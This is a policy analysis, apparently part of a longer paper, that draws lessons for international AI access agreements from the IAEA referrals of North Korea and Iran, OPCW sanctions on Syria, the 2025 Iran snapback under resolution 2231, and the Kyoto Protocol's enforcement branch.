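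The Council later appointed a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted to keep it, and China abstained. The panel had been looking into reports that North Korea was sending arms to Russia for the war in Ukraine, so Russia in effect closed an investigation into its own conduct. The sanctions stayed in force. The United States and ten of its allies or partners, including South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team, but that membership makes the team's reports easier for others to dismiss.

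### Iran's first referral

Iran's case began much the same way but led to sanctions. In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had concealed enrichment and plutonium work for many years. The Board criticised Iran but made no formal finding of non-compliance, because France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Tehran. It made that finding only on 24 September 2005, voting 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions, and postponed reporting Iran to the Security Council. Iran then resumed enrichment work, and on 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report it.

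In July 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. Iran did not, and on 23 December the Council unanimously imposed sanctions. Russia and China could each have vetoed them, but both voted in favour, Russia in return for an exemption that protected its contract for the power reactor it was building for Iran at Bushehr.

The Council suspended these sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. They returned in September 2025 through a reverse-veto procedure that Russia and China could not block.

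### One finding or two

By then the Board had made a new finding, but published accounts differ on its date. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026, after Iran refused to let inspectors into nuclear sites bombed the year before. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) mentions findings in both June 2025 and June 2026.

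The IAEA Board made its finding of non-compliance against Iran in June 2025 and did not make a second one in June 2026. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), adopted on 12 June 2025, "finds" that Iran's many failures to cooperate since 2019 constitute non-compliance. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), adopted on 10 June 2026 by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, only "recalls" those failures and regrets that Iran has not remedied them. Introducing the second resolution in a speech that the UK government published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), its sponsors said the Board had made its determination "one year ago".

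The date of the finding affects how fair it looks. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the vote (Murphy, 2026), and the United States soon joined in. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argues that those attacks caused what the Board calls non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). That would be a strong defence against a finding made in June 2026, but it cannot excuse conduct that the Board had already condemned before the attacks began.

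The 2025 finding concerned old evidence. Inspectors had detected uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, and the Director General concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three of them, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The Board noted that Iran had cleaned up locations and given explanations that were not technically credible. It found that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted to weapons. Inspectors could support this finding, but the Board did not go further and find that Iran was building a bomb.

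Baghaei's argument is stronger against the complaint that the Board added in 2026. Since the attacks, inspectors have been unable to check Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which the agency had put at 440.9 kilograms. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible". But inspectors did reach the Bushehr reactor, which had not been bombed, in June 2026, and Iran could have supplied written information about its uranium without giving access to the damaged sites. In their September speech, which the UK government published under the same title, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors said that, according to the Director General's latest report, Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the following reporting period.

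### Fifteen months from finding to referral

The Board put off its report to the Security Council in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026, each time giving Iran another chance to cooperate. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions. One member could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The resolution's sponsors said it met an obligation that the Board had deferred for over a year.

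The delay gave diplomacy time, but it also let the members use a duty as leverage in negotiations. If a recipient of AI benefits were in Iran's position, neither it nor the companies supplying it would know whether a finding meant a penalty next week or next year.

Few observers expected the report to lead to new sanctions. The Arms Control Association judged Council action unlikely because Russia and China, which had joined Iran in condemning the resolution, each hold a veto. Soon afterwards, on 17 September, they vetoed an American proposal to renew for another year the panel of experts that monitors the restored sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

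The veto ended a panel that had never started work. The Council had authorised it a year earlier and the UN Secretary-General had proposed experts, but the members never approved them, as AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal* (2026) reports. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) had already described the committee above the panel as paralysed in the week before the veto. The sanctions remain legally binding, but the Council has no experts of its own to report who is breaking them.

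Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, accused Russia and China of hiding their own dealings with Iran. Russia replied that the return of the sanctions was illegal. Its delegation said the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear question ended when the resolution endorsing the 2015 deal expired on 18 October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). At a General Assembly debate on the veto, the Chinese delegate Sun Lei blamed the United States for leaving the 2015 deal and for attacking Iran twice during negotiations. An EU representative replied that no state should stop the Council from functioning, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

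The Council met to discuss the Board's report on 27 October. Director General Rafael Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Russia rejected the legality of the meeting, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Russia can veto any resulting penalty, although it could not veto the discussion.

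### Five reports to the Council

Set side by side, the votes show how little the size of the Board's majority predicts what the Council will do.

| Date of the Board's vote | State | For, against, abstaining | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1993 | North Korea | 28, 2, 4 | Asked it to reconsider leaving the treaty |
| 12 February 2003 | North Korea | 31, 0, 2 | Nothing until missile and nuclear tests in 2006 |
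| 4 February 2006 | Iran | 27, 3, 5 | Imposed sanctions in December 2006 |
| 9 June 2011 | Syria | 17, 6, 11 | Took no measures |
| 9 September 2026 | Iran | 23, 3, 8 | Held a meeting on 27 October |

The Syrian case concerned a building that Israel had bombed in 2007 and that the agency later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor. Russia and China voted in Vienna against reporting Syria to the Security Council, where they could have vetoed any measure. The Syrian vote was the only one of the five that abstainers could have changed. If all eleven had voted against, the resolution would have failed on a 17 to 17 tie. The 2026 report on Iran would still have passed, by 23 to 11, if every abstainer had voted against it.

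As Baghaei complained, about a third of the Board opposed the 2026 resolution or withheld support, but most of those states abstained. Abstaining lets a government avoid offending either side while the majority goes ahead.

### Syria's chemical weapons and the power to name a culprit

Syria's use of chemical weapons led states to look for a way to bypass the Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the Chemical Weapons Convention, is structured like the IAEA, with inspectors, an Executive Council of 41 governments and an annual Conference of all members. Syria joined the convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the Security Council promised to impose measures if Syria broke its new commitments.

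At first, the OPCW's investigators could determine whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. It attributed several chlorine attacks to the Syrian government and mustard gas attacks to the Islamic State group. In October 2017 it concluded that the government had released sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

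Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the investigation on 24 October 2017, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out. It vetoed two more attempts on 16 and 17 November, including a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension, and the investigation closed. Russia argued that the investigators had relied on poor methods and had not collected their own samples at the site. The investigators reached their findings independently, but the Security Council had to renew their mandate each time it ran out, so Russia could end their work with a veto whether or not its criticism was fair.

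Supporters of the investigation then took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 its Conference voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself, exceeding the required two-thirds of members present and voting. In November opponents contested the budget for this work, but the Conference approved it by 99 votes to 27. The team that does this work does not depend on the Security Council for its mandate.

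In April 2020 the team reported that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks. Syria did not comply, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Abstentions do not count as votes, so 85% of the votes supported the suspension. If every abstaining state had voted no, support would have been 64%, just short of two-thirds. A two-thirds rule therefore gives undecided states more power to protect a violator than the IAEA's simple majority does, though far less than a veto.

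Syria lost its right to vote in the Conference and the Executive Council, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the organisation. The penalty was mainly symbolic, and Syria kept all its duties, including admitting inspectors. In November 2023 the Conference went further and recommended that members stop transferring certain chemicals and equipment to Syria, but it could only recommend this, and each government had to decide whether to comply.

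President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities invited the inspectors back and promised to destroy what remained of the arsenal, but well into 2025 Syria still lacked the vote it had lost for the Assad government's crimes. Under the 2021 decision, the Conference restores the suspended rights once the Director-General has reported that Syria has completed the required measures.

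### What a vote by many governments adds

The clearest advantage of a treaty body is that a provider has to persuade other governments before it obtains a finding. The United States could cut off Anthropic's foreign users with one official's signature. It needed a majority of the IAEA board to report Iran to the Security Council, and Argentina, Chile, Japan and Peru were among the states that joined it in sponsoring the resolution. A recipient will find it harder to dismiss such a finding as one rival's pretext, and third countries have more reason to respect a penalty based on it.

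Members also share the evidence. In 2025 the Board decided to publish its resolution and the Director General's reports on Iran, so outsiders can see which sites and unanswered questions it was concerned about. Iran could respond in detail, and it circulated its own explanatory note through the agency. The Statute adds some protection against linkage, because it forbids the agency to attach political, economic or military conditions to its assistance that are incompatible with the Statute.

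That protection does not bind the members when they vote. In July 2005 the United States offered India the nuclear cooperation that led to their 2008 agreement. India sat on the Board, and in January 2006 the American ambassador in New Delhi warned publicly that the offer would fail in Congress if India did not vote to report Iran. American officials said that he had been expressing a personal view. India voted with the United States and said that it had decided on the merits. A provider that cannot decide a case alone can still use the benefits it offers to influence the governments that vote on it.

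The Board has also treated similar conduct differently. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%, and had separated plutonium in the 1980s. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance and did not report the matter to the Security Council. It had respectable reasons, since the quantities were small and South Korea cooperated once the matter came out. But the Statute does not exempt small violations or friendly governments, and Iran could fairly ask why the rules were more flexible for an American ally.

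In these examples, members mostly delayed or softened a finding. More rarely, they have penalized a state that had not violated safeguards. In 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the agency's General Conference suspended technical assistance to Israel, although nobody had accused it of breaking a safeguards agreement. The following year a narrow majority rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the United States walked out and withheld its contributions until early 1983. A majority can therefore penalize a recipient over an unrelated dispute, and a large provider can retaliate by withholding funds from the treaty body.

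Iran's officials repeated the charge of bias in 2026. Najafi called the September resolution a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's impartiality, according to AP (2026). In Najafi (2026), *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*, he accused the United States of violating an agreement signed in Islamabad a week after the Board had backed diplomacy that June. A country at war with Iran helped write the resolution, which is awkward, but the underlying evidence came from inspectors who had been asking about the same uranium particles since 2019, well before the war.

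A more basic weakness is that a treaty body cannot make a provider keep supplying a recipient that has complied. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions while the IAEA was still confirming Iran's compliance. Iran later reduced its own compliance. The IAEA's reports made clear that the United States had broken the deal first, but they did not restore Iran's sanctions relief.

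### Goldschmidt's measures agreed in advance

Pierre Goldschmidt, the former IAEA safeguards chief who criticised the draft rules of the fuel bank, proposed a way to reduce the Security Council's role in individual cases. After leaving the agency in 2005, he argued that the Council should adopt one binding resolution that named no country and specified what had to happen whenever the IAEA Board found a state in non-compliance.

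The state would first have to give inspectors wider access than an ordinary safeguards agreement provides, including to people and documents, until the agency could confirm that the state's declarations were complete. It would also have to suspend enrichment and plutonium separation, and keep its nuclear facilities under safeguards even if it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea did in 2003.

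As with the fuel bank's criteria, governments would have agreed on the rule before they knew which government's ally it would affect. Permanent members could still have vetoed the general resolution, but once it was in place they could not have protected a particular state by refusing to vote. Iran would have been legally bound to stop enriching in September 2005, when the Board made its finding, instead of ten months later.

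The Council has never adopted such a resolution. The permanent members would have to give up the freedom to judge each case by their own interests, and they seem unlikely to gain anything they value as much in return. Many states without nuclear weapons also dislike the Council making general laws, especially laws that add to their obligations without limiting the nuclear powers' arsenals.

In September 2009 the Council took a smaller step. In resolution 1887, it encouraged suppliers to make nuclear exports conditional on a right to demand the material and equipment back if the IAEA Board found the recipient in non-compliance. Under this arrangement, the treaty body determines non-compliance and the provider withdraws the benefit, without another Council vote. But the Council only encouraged the condition, so each supplier decides whether to write it into its contracts and whether to use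 it.

Automatic penalties could also make the first vote harder to win. Board members took 15 months to send the Security Council a finding they had already made, even though they expected the Council to do little with it. If the finding itself had triggered heavy obligations, some of the 19 governments that supported it in June 2025 might have abstained. If five had done so, and Iran's friends had persuaded the 11 abstaining states to vote against, the finding would have failed on a tie of 14 to 14. An AI agreement with automatic penalties could reduce this problem by starting with mild, reversible ones, such as extra inspections or a short pause in new chip deliveries, so that voting for a finding would not immediately commit a government to the heaviest penalty.

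## The Iran snapback, a procedure designed to get round the veto

Goldschmidt wanted the Security Council to agree on the consequences of a violation before it knew whose ally had committed one. The Council has done something similar for one country, Iran. In July 2015, when it endorsed Iran's nuclear deal with six powers, it also settled how UN sanctions would return if Iran broke the deal, under voting rules that stopped any permanent member from blocking their return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) used this procedure, known as the snapback, in August 2025. Russia and China lost the votes and have refused to accept the result.

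The deal had the same basic form as a conditional AI bargain. Iran was to give up two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and 98% of its enriched uranium, while the IAEA checked that it complied. In return, it got relief from sanctions. Resolution 2231, reproduced in full in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), ended the Council's earlier sanctions once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps. No single provider controlled this benefit, because any country that traded with Iran supplied part of it. Many governments would therefore have to cooperate to take it away.

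### Sixty-five days from complaint to sanctions

The deal between the E3/EU+3 and Iran set a deadline for each stage of a dispute. A participant first took its complaint to the Joint Commission, a committee of all the parties. If the commission did not resolve it, the complaint could go to the foreign ministers, a three-person advisory board, or both at once.

| Stage | Time allowed | Days since the complaint |
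|---|---|---|
| The Joint Commission discusses the complaint | 15 days | 15 |
| Ministers, the advisory board or both consider it | 15 days each, in parallel | 30 |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days | 35 |
| The Security Council can vote to keep the relief | 30 days from the notice | 65 |

Only a consensus could extend the first two stages, so the accused state could not prolong them without the complainant's agreement. The only outside opinion in the process would come from the advisory board, and it was not binding. Each side would choose one board member and the third would be independent, but the deal did not say how to choose the independent member (Curtis and Lincy, 2020, *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*).

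If the complainant was still dissatisfied after these 35 days, it decided for itself whether the problem amounted to "significant non-performance" and, if so, could notify the Security Council. It did not need an inspector to confirm the breach or a majority to agree.

The notice started a 30-day countdown. Any Council member could propose a resolution to keep the relief. If none did so within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the Council adopted one, the old sanctions would return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The complainant could stop the countdown by telling the Council that the parties had resolved the problem.

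### Turning the veto round

New UN sanctions need nine votes and no veto. Resolution 2231 applied the same rule to continuing Iran's sanctions relief. If the United States had accused Iran of cheating in 2016, while it was still in the deal, it could have sent the notice and then vetoed the resolution to keep the relief. The sanctions would have returned even if the other fourteen members had voted to keep the relief. Russia could not have used its veto to stop this, because it would have needed the resolution to pass.

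France and the United Kingdom had the same power as the United States. Germany could start the countdown but had no veto, so it needed either a permanent member to use one or at least seven Council members to withhold their votes.

The snapback power was of little use to Iran, the recipient of the sanctions relief. Iran could complain that others had broken the deal, but if it took the complaint to the Council, the Council would vote on whether Iran should keep its own relief. As Curtis and Lincy observe, American and European negotiators had designed the process for Iranian violations. A recipient that believed its providers had broken the deal could only stop meeting its own commitments.

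The resolution also contained a reverse veto that favoured supply. Countries that wanted to sell Iran certain nuclear goods needed a recommendation from the Joint Commission, and the sale could then go ahead unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting the recommendation within five working days. Russia alone could have protected a recommended sale by vetoing that resolution. An AI agreement could use the same default for chip deliveries, letting each shipment go ahead unless members voted to stop it.

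Whether a reverse veto helps or harms depends on how likely the accusation is to be true. With the five veto-holders and damage figures from the earlier invented example, an ordinary vote withdraws the benefit 33% of the time and a reversed vote 67% of the time. If the probability of a violation is 90%, the expected loss is about 43 under the ordinary rule and 23 under the reversed one. If the probability is 10%, the losses are about 14 and 20. The two rules have the same expected loss at 30%, which is also the threshold at which a neutral decider would withdraw the benefit.

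The reversed rule therefore works best if something filters out weak accusations before the countdown starts. Resolution 2231 had no such filter, because the complainant only had to believe its own accusation.

### An American notice from outside the deal

In August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger the snapback. Iran had been exceeding the deal's nuclear limits since July 2019, but it started doing so only after the United States had withdrawn the sanctions relief it had promised.

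The American argument relied on resolution 2231, which names the United States among the "JCPOA participants" (JCPOA is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the deal's formal title) and has no provision for removing a state that leaves. Six months earlier, Curtis and Lincy had mentioned news reports of a State Department legal opinion making a similar argument. Other Council members widely dismissed the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), and the sanctions relief stayed in place.

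The American reading was grammatically possible, but it would have let a provider withdraw its own benefit, wait for the recipient to stop complying, and then use that reaction to take away the benefits everyone else provided. An inspector's report would not have prevented this, because Iran had exceeded its limits. An AI agreement would need a separate rule that a provider loses its right to complain once it stops supplying what it promised.

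The members who ignored the American notice also showed that the snapback was less automatic than it looked. Somebody has to accept that a notice is valid, and resolution 2231 contained no rule for who decides this.

### The European notice of August 2025

The E3 had used the first stage of the dispute process in January 2020, hoping to put pressure on Iran without ending the deal. Josep Borrell, the EU official in charge of the process, extended the discussions within ten days and soon said he would "continuously postpone" the deadline. The E3 later suspended the complaint.

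The snapback was due to lapse on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 would expire and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue. Russia would hold the Council's presidency that month, so the E3 wanted to finish before October. In the summer they offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back into its nuclear sites, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

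The third condition went beyond the deal. Iran had not promised to negotiate with a country that had left the deal, as the United States had, and the United States had also bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June. The talks would still have been about Iran's nuclear programme, so the condition was much more closely related to the deal than Ukraine's minerals were to Starlink. But it shows how a complainant can ask for more than compliance when it alone can stop the countdown.

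On 28 August the E3 (2025) notified the Council of Iran's "significant non-performance". Each of the three governments acted individually, so the notice would stand even if one of them had no right to send it. Iran had more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, and it had enriched some of it to 60%. The deal's limit was 3.67%, and experts consider roughly 90% weapons-grade. The IAEA Board had also found Iran in breach of its separate safeguards agreement in June. The main dispute was whether the American exit had excused Iran's conduct.

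South Korea, as Council president, was obliged by the procedure to introduce a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, and did so on 8 September. The next day in Cairo, Iran and the IAEA agreed on how to resume inspections, but the E3 were not satisfied. The Council voted on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported keeping the relief, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

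Russia and China then asked for a vote on their own proposal to extend resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026. An early Russian draft would have stopped the Council from considering the matter during the extension, according to a second Security Council Report briefing also titled *Iran* (2025). Russia and China removed that clause, but Western members still objected that Iran would get the extra time without having to do anything in return. The proposal failed on 26 September with the same tally, 4 to 9 with 2 abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*).

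Each proposal for sanctions relief received only four votes, too few to pass even without a veto. The reversed default still decided the outcome. Under the ordinary rule, the nine governments that voted against relief would have had just enough votes to restore the sanctions, but Russia or China could have vetoed the move. Instead, the sanctions returned without further Council action at the end of 27 September (28 September GMT). They again forbade Iran to enrich uranium and restricted its arms trade, finance and shipping.

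### Four objections from Iran, Russia and China

In letters and speeches since August 2025, Iran, Russia and China have argued that the snapback never took place. Their best argument is that the E3 skipped most of the dispute process. Mohammadhossein Sedehi, in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, says the Joint Commission never convened on the E3's 2020 complaint and that nobody took the later steps. Yet the deal requires a notice to the Council to describe the complainant's "good-faith efforts" to exhaust the process.

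The E3's own record makes this objection more awkward. In 2020 they told Iran that it could not reduce its compliance because it had never used the formal procedure. Iran replied that it had complained in May 2018 and obtained meetings of the Commission and the ministers. In a later letter, Iran's Foreign Ministry called this the only complaint that the other participants had fully recognised and that had run its full course.

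Britain replied that the resolution requires none of this. Ambassador Barbara Woodward told the Council that "all that is required" is a notice from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance, according to Mishra, in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. The resolution's wording supports her, since paragraph 11 starts the countdown on receipt of such a notice and paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures first. Sedehi answers that the two belong together because the deal is annexed to the resolution. That reading makes the E3's case harder, though the deal asks for efforts to exhaust the process and does not plainly say that every stage must be complete. No court has ruled on the point, and a reasonable lawyer could take either side.

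The second objection is that the E3 acted in bad faith. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told the Council that Iran had met the E3's concerns in Cairo, and that the Europeans had dropped, under American pressure, an understanding he had reached with the French foreign minister. But the Cairo agreement set no deadlines for Iran, and nobody could have verified within the 30 days that Iran was carrying it out. France's ambassador said Iran had not met even the minimal demand of revealing where its 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were. Araghchi's objection has some political force, but the resolution let the state that brought the complaint decide whether the problem was solved.

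Iran and its allies also argue that the E3 could not enforce a deal they had broken themselves. The E3 had promised to help Iran benefit from sanctions relief, but trade suffered after the United States restored its sanctions. The E3 also kept their national sanctions beyond October 2023, when some of the deal's restrictions expired, citing Iran's violations. The joint letter quotes the International Court of Justice's principle that a party that does not fulfil its obligations under a relationship cannot keep its rights under it.

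This objection is fair as a point about the deal's history, since Iran lost much of the deal's benefit while it was still complying, but it is weaker as a legal bar. Sedehi notes that the Court has repeatedly refused to dismiss claims merely because the claimant had behaved badly, and suggests that an argument from reciprocity would be sounder. The objection also applies less well to the E3 than it did to the United States in 2020, because the E3 stayed in the deal and spent years trying to save it. At a Council meeting recorded in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), France said the Europeans had taken every possible measure to carry out their part.

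The last objection is that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and the sanctions ended with it. This argument fails on its own because, under paragraph 9, the resolution does not expire if the snapback has already restored the old sanctions. The resolution therefore expired on schedule only if the E3's notice was invalid, which the other three objections have to establish.

China adds that the Council never reached a consensus on whether the E3 could use the procedure. That is true, but the procedure was designed to work without one. Nobody, however, had clear authority to rule on whether the notice was valid. The UN Secretariat treated it as valid and put the sanctions list back online, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Russia accused the Secretariat of breaching its duty of independence under the UN Charter.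 In practice, each government decides for itself whether the sanctions are in force.

### Sanctions without a working committee

After the second vote, Russia's delegate told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." The snapback has failed the test proposed by Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge success by whether the United States and Europe could recreate a panel of experts to help with enforcement.

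The Council had assigned the day-to-day work to the 1737 committee, named after the 2006 resolution that created it. All fifteen Council members belong to it, and it decides by consensus. The chair circulates a proposal, which passes if no member objects within ten days, so Pakistan can block it as easily as Russia or China can. The 2015 negotiators had got round the veto for restoring sanctions, but the committee meant to apply them could still deadlock.

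Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) reports that the committee held no meetings in its first nine months, up to 8 June 2026. It approved neither an American proposal to update the list of people and companies under sanctions nor the UN's eight nominees for the expert panel, apparently because Russia and China opposed them. The two countries also blocked the committee's draft report on its own inactivity.

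The committee handled 13 requests to exempt assets from the freeze and objected to none of them. Russia and China responded to each by writing that they did not recognise the committee. The committee could still relax the sanctions in individual cases because proposals pass unless someone objects, but it could not add anyone to the list.

The dispute over the 1737 committee also kept Council members from agreeing on who should chair the Council's subsidiary bodies in 2026. Russia accused the Europeans of holding the whole Council "hostage" by insisting that the committee be part of any deal on chairs. In June, Liberia proposed that the Secretariat report on the sanctions for the time being, so that some monitoring would continue.

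By 10 September the committee still had no chair or expert panel, according to The National. A week later Russia and China vetoed the panel, whose members the Council could appoint only by consensus, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The United States said it would now concentrate on appointing a committee chair and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu. Two weeks after the veto, it was also seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*.

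The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* reports that the committee, unlike the panel, has no fixed term. The committee therefore survives without a renewal that opponents could veto, though they can still keep it from doing anything.

Neither side had changed its position when the Council met again on 7 December 2026. Russia and China opposed holding the meeting, and Iran's deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, said the UN had no legal basis even to report on the matter, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026).

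The United Kingdom's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, insisted to the General Assembly that the sanctions bind every UN member (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). Governments that agree can enforce them at home. But the American ambassador accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 despite the restored arms embargo, according to VOA. Russia considers the embargo void, and the committee cannot respond because Russia sits on it. Sedehi expects other states to cite the legal dispute as a reason not to apply the sanctions.

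### One accuser's power over a benefit

The snapback got round the veto, as it was designed to. Russia and China both had a veto and wanted Iran to keep its sanctions relief, but Iran lost it within 30 days of the notice. That was faster than in North Korea's case, where the first sanctions came three and a half years after the second report.

The procedure also lets one hostile participant with a veto end the benefit, whatever the evidence. In 2025 the E3 had the support of a majority of the Council and an extensive record of Iranian violations, so the power did little harm by itself. A permanent member with neither would have had the same legal power. World Trade Organization members use a similar voting rule for trade retaliation, but a panel rules on the breach first.

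Losing the benefit this way is also much easier than getting it back. Once the 30 days have passed, only a new Council resolution can lift the sanctions, and the ordinary veto applies to it. Even if Iran complied fully, the United States, France or the United Kingdom could keep the sanctions in force on its own. American diplomats pointed out in September 2025 that the Council could still remove the sanctions through diplomacy, but Iran would have to satisfy every permanent member. An AI agreement could avoid this by giving each withdrawal of benefits an end date, so that members would have to vote again to prolong it.

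The procedure was also all or nothing. The deal let a dissatisfied participant stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part", but a notice to the Council brought back every provision of six resolutions. Iran had declared in advance that it would then consider itself free of its commitments. A withdrawal that large leaves the recipient with no benefit to protect and little reason to keep to its limits. Stopping one delivery of chips, or access to only the most capable model, would leave it with benefits it could still lose.

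### A provider that needs nobody's help

Sanctions relief is difficult to withdraw because so many countries supply it. Model access over the internet is much easier to withdraw. If the United States ordered an American company to cut off a recipient, the recipient would lose access even if Russia and China called the order void. No committee would have to list anyone or appoint experts. Withdrawal would largely avoid the dependence on other countries' cooperation that crippled the Iran sanctions.

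The main reason for reversing the veto would not apply to a provider that can close accounts itself. Negotiators reversed it in 2015 because they needed a binding UN decision and expected Russia and China to block it, whereas such a provider does not need the other members' votes. A treaty could usefully restrain the provider, but the snapback's voting rule would restrain it very little. The United States could accuse a recipient, veto the resolution to continue its access and then close the accounts itself. The cut-off would comply with the agreement even if every other member thought the recipient innocent.

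The usual default is therefore safer for model access: the recipient keeps access unless other members or an independent verifier confirm the breach. The provider should not be able to veto that decision. For emergencies, the agreement could add the short suspension that the Anthropic case suggested. Access would resume after, say, 30 days unless the accuser persuaded the members to vote to prolong the suspension.

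The 65-day process of 2015 would be too slow for an accusation about a running AI system. It would also warn the recipient state, which could use the time to finish a forbidden training run or move its work to another supplier.

A second supplier brings back part of the execution problem. If a Chinese company began supplying a recipient that American companies had cut off, the recipient would get worse or less convenient service but could continue the forbidden work. The American cut-off would then prevent less of the damage from a violation, so justifying it would take stronger evidence, as with chips already delivered.

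A reversed vote makes more sense where a withdrawal depends on several suppliers, as with a joint halt to chip exports, because no supplier could veto the halt to protect its own customer. But the Iran case suggests that the members should also appoint and fund the monitors before any dispute arises, with a mandate that does not need renewal during one. Otherwise a supplier that lost the vote could keep shipping chips and block every attempt to investigate.

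## The Kyoto Protocol's expert panel that suspended trading rights

Between 2008 and 2011, a panel of ten people suspended six European countries from the international carbon market. The panel, part of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, is the closest precedent for independent experts withdrawing a valuable benefit from a state. Its members served as individuals rather than as government delegates, and no state could veto their decisions. They were in office before the first dispute began, unlike the experts who were supposed to monitor the restored sanctions on Iran.

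Kyoto limited the greenhouse gas emissions of rich countries and of formerly communist countries in transition to a market economy. Each had an allowance, in tonnes, for 2008 to 2012. A country that emitted less could sell the rest, and one that emitted more could buy extra allowances or earn credits by paying for cuts abroad. Many transition countries had large surpluses to sell because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. But buyers needed to know that a seller had emitted less than its allowance, so a country could trade only if its greenhouse gas accounts met set standards.

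### From a reviewer's question to a suspension

The UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) sets out how a country could lose this right. (The UNFCCC is the UN climate convention, Kyoto's parent treaty.)

1. A team of expert reviewers examines a country's accounts. If a problem remains unresolved, the team's report raises a "question of implementation". Another country can also raise one if it has supporting information.
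2. The enforcement branch, the ten-member half of the treaty's Compliance Committee that can impose penalties, has two weeks to check that the question is serious and has enough evidence behind it.
3. If the branch proceeds, the country has four weeks to submit a written defence and can ask for a hearing, which is normally public.
4. The branch makes a preliminary finding within six weeks of notifying the country, or within two weeks of the hearing if that is sooner.
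5. The country has four weeks to respond, and the branch then has two weeks to make its final decision.
6. If the country fails to meet a condition for trading, the branch "shall suspend" its right to trade.
7. The country can later apply to have the right restored. If reviewers report that the problem is gone, the branch must restore it unless it disagrees with them.

The time limits add up to 14 weeks from when the branch receives a question to when it imposes a suspension. The branch has to judge whether the accounts meet the standards, but if it finds that they do not, it cannot issue only a warning.

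The treaty's member states elect the branch's ten members, normally for four years, and nobody may serve more than two terms in a row. One member comes from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from the small island states, two from countries with emission limits and two from countries without them. All must have legal experience. The accused country can speak at the hearing, but its representatives must leave before the branch deliberates.

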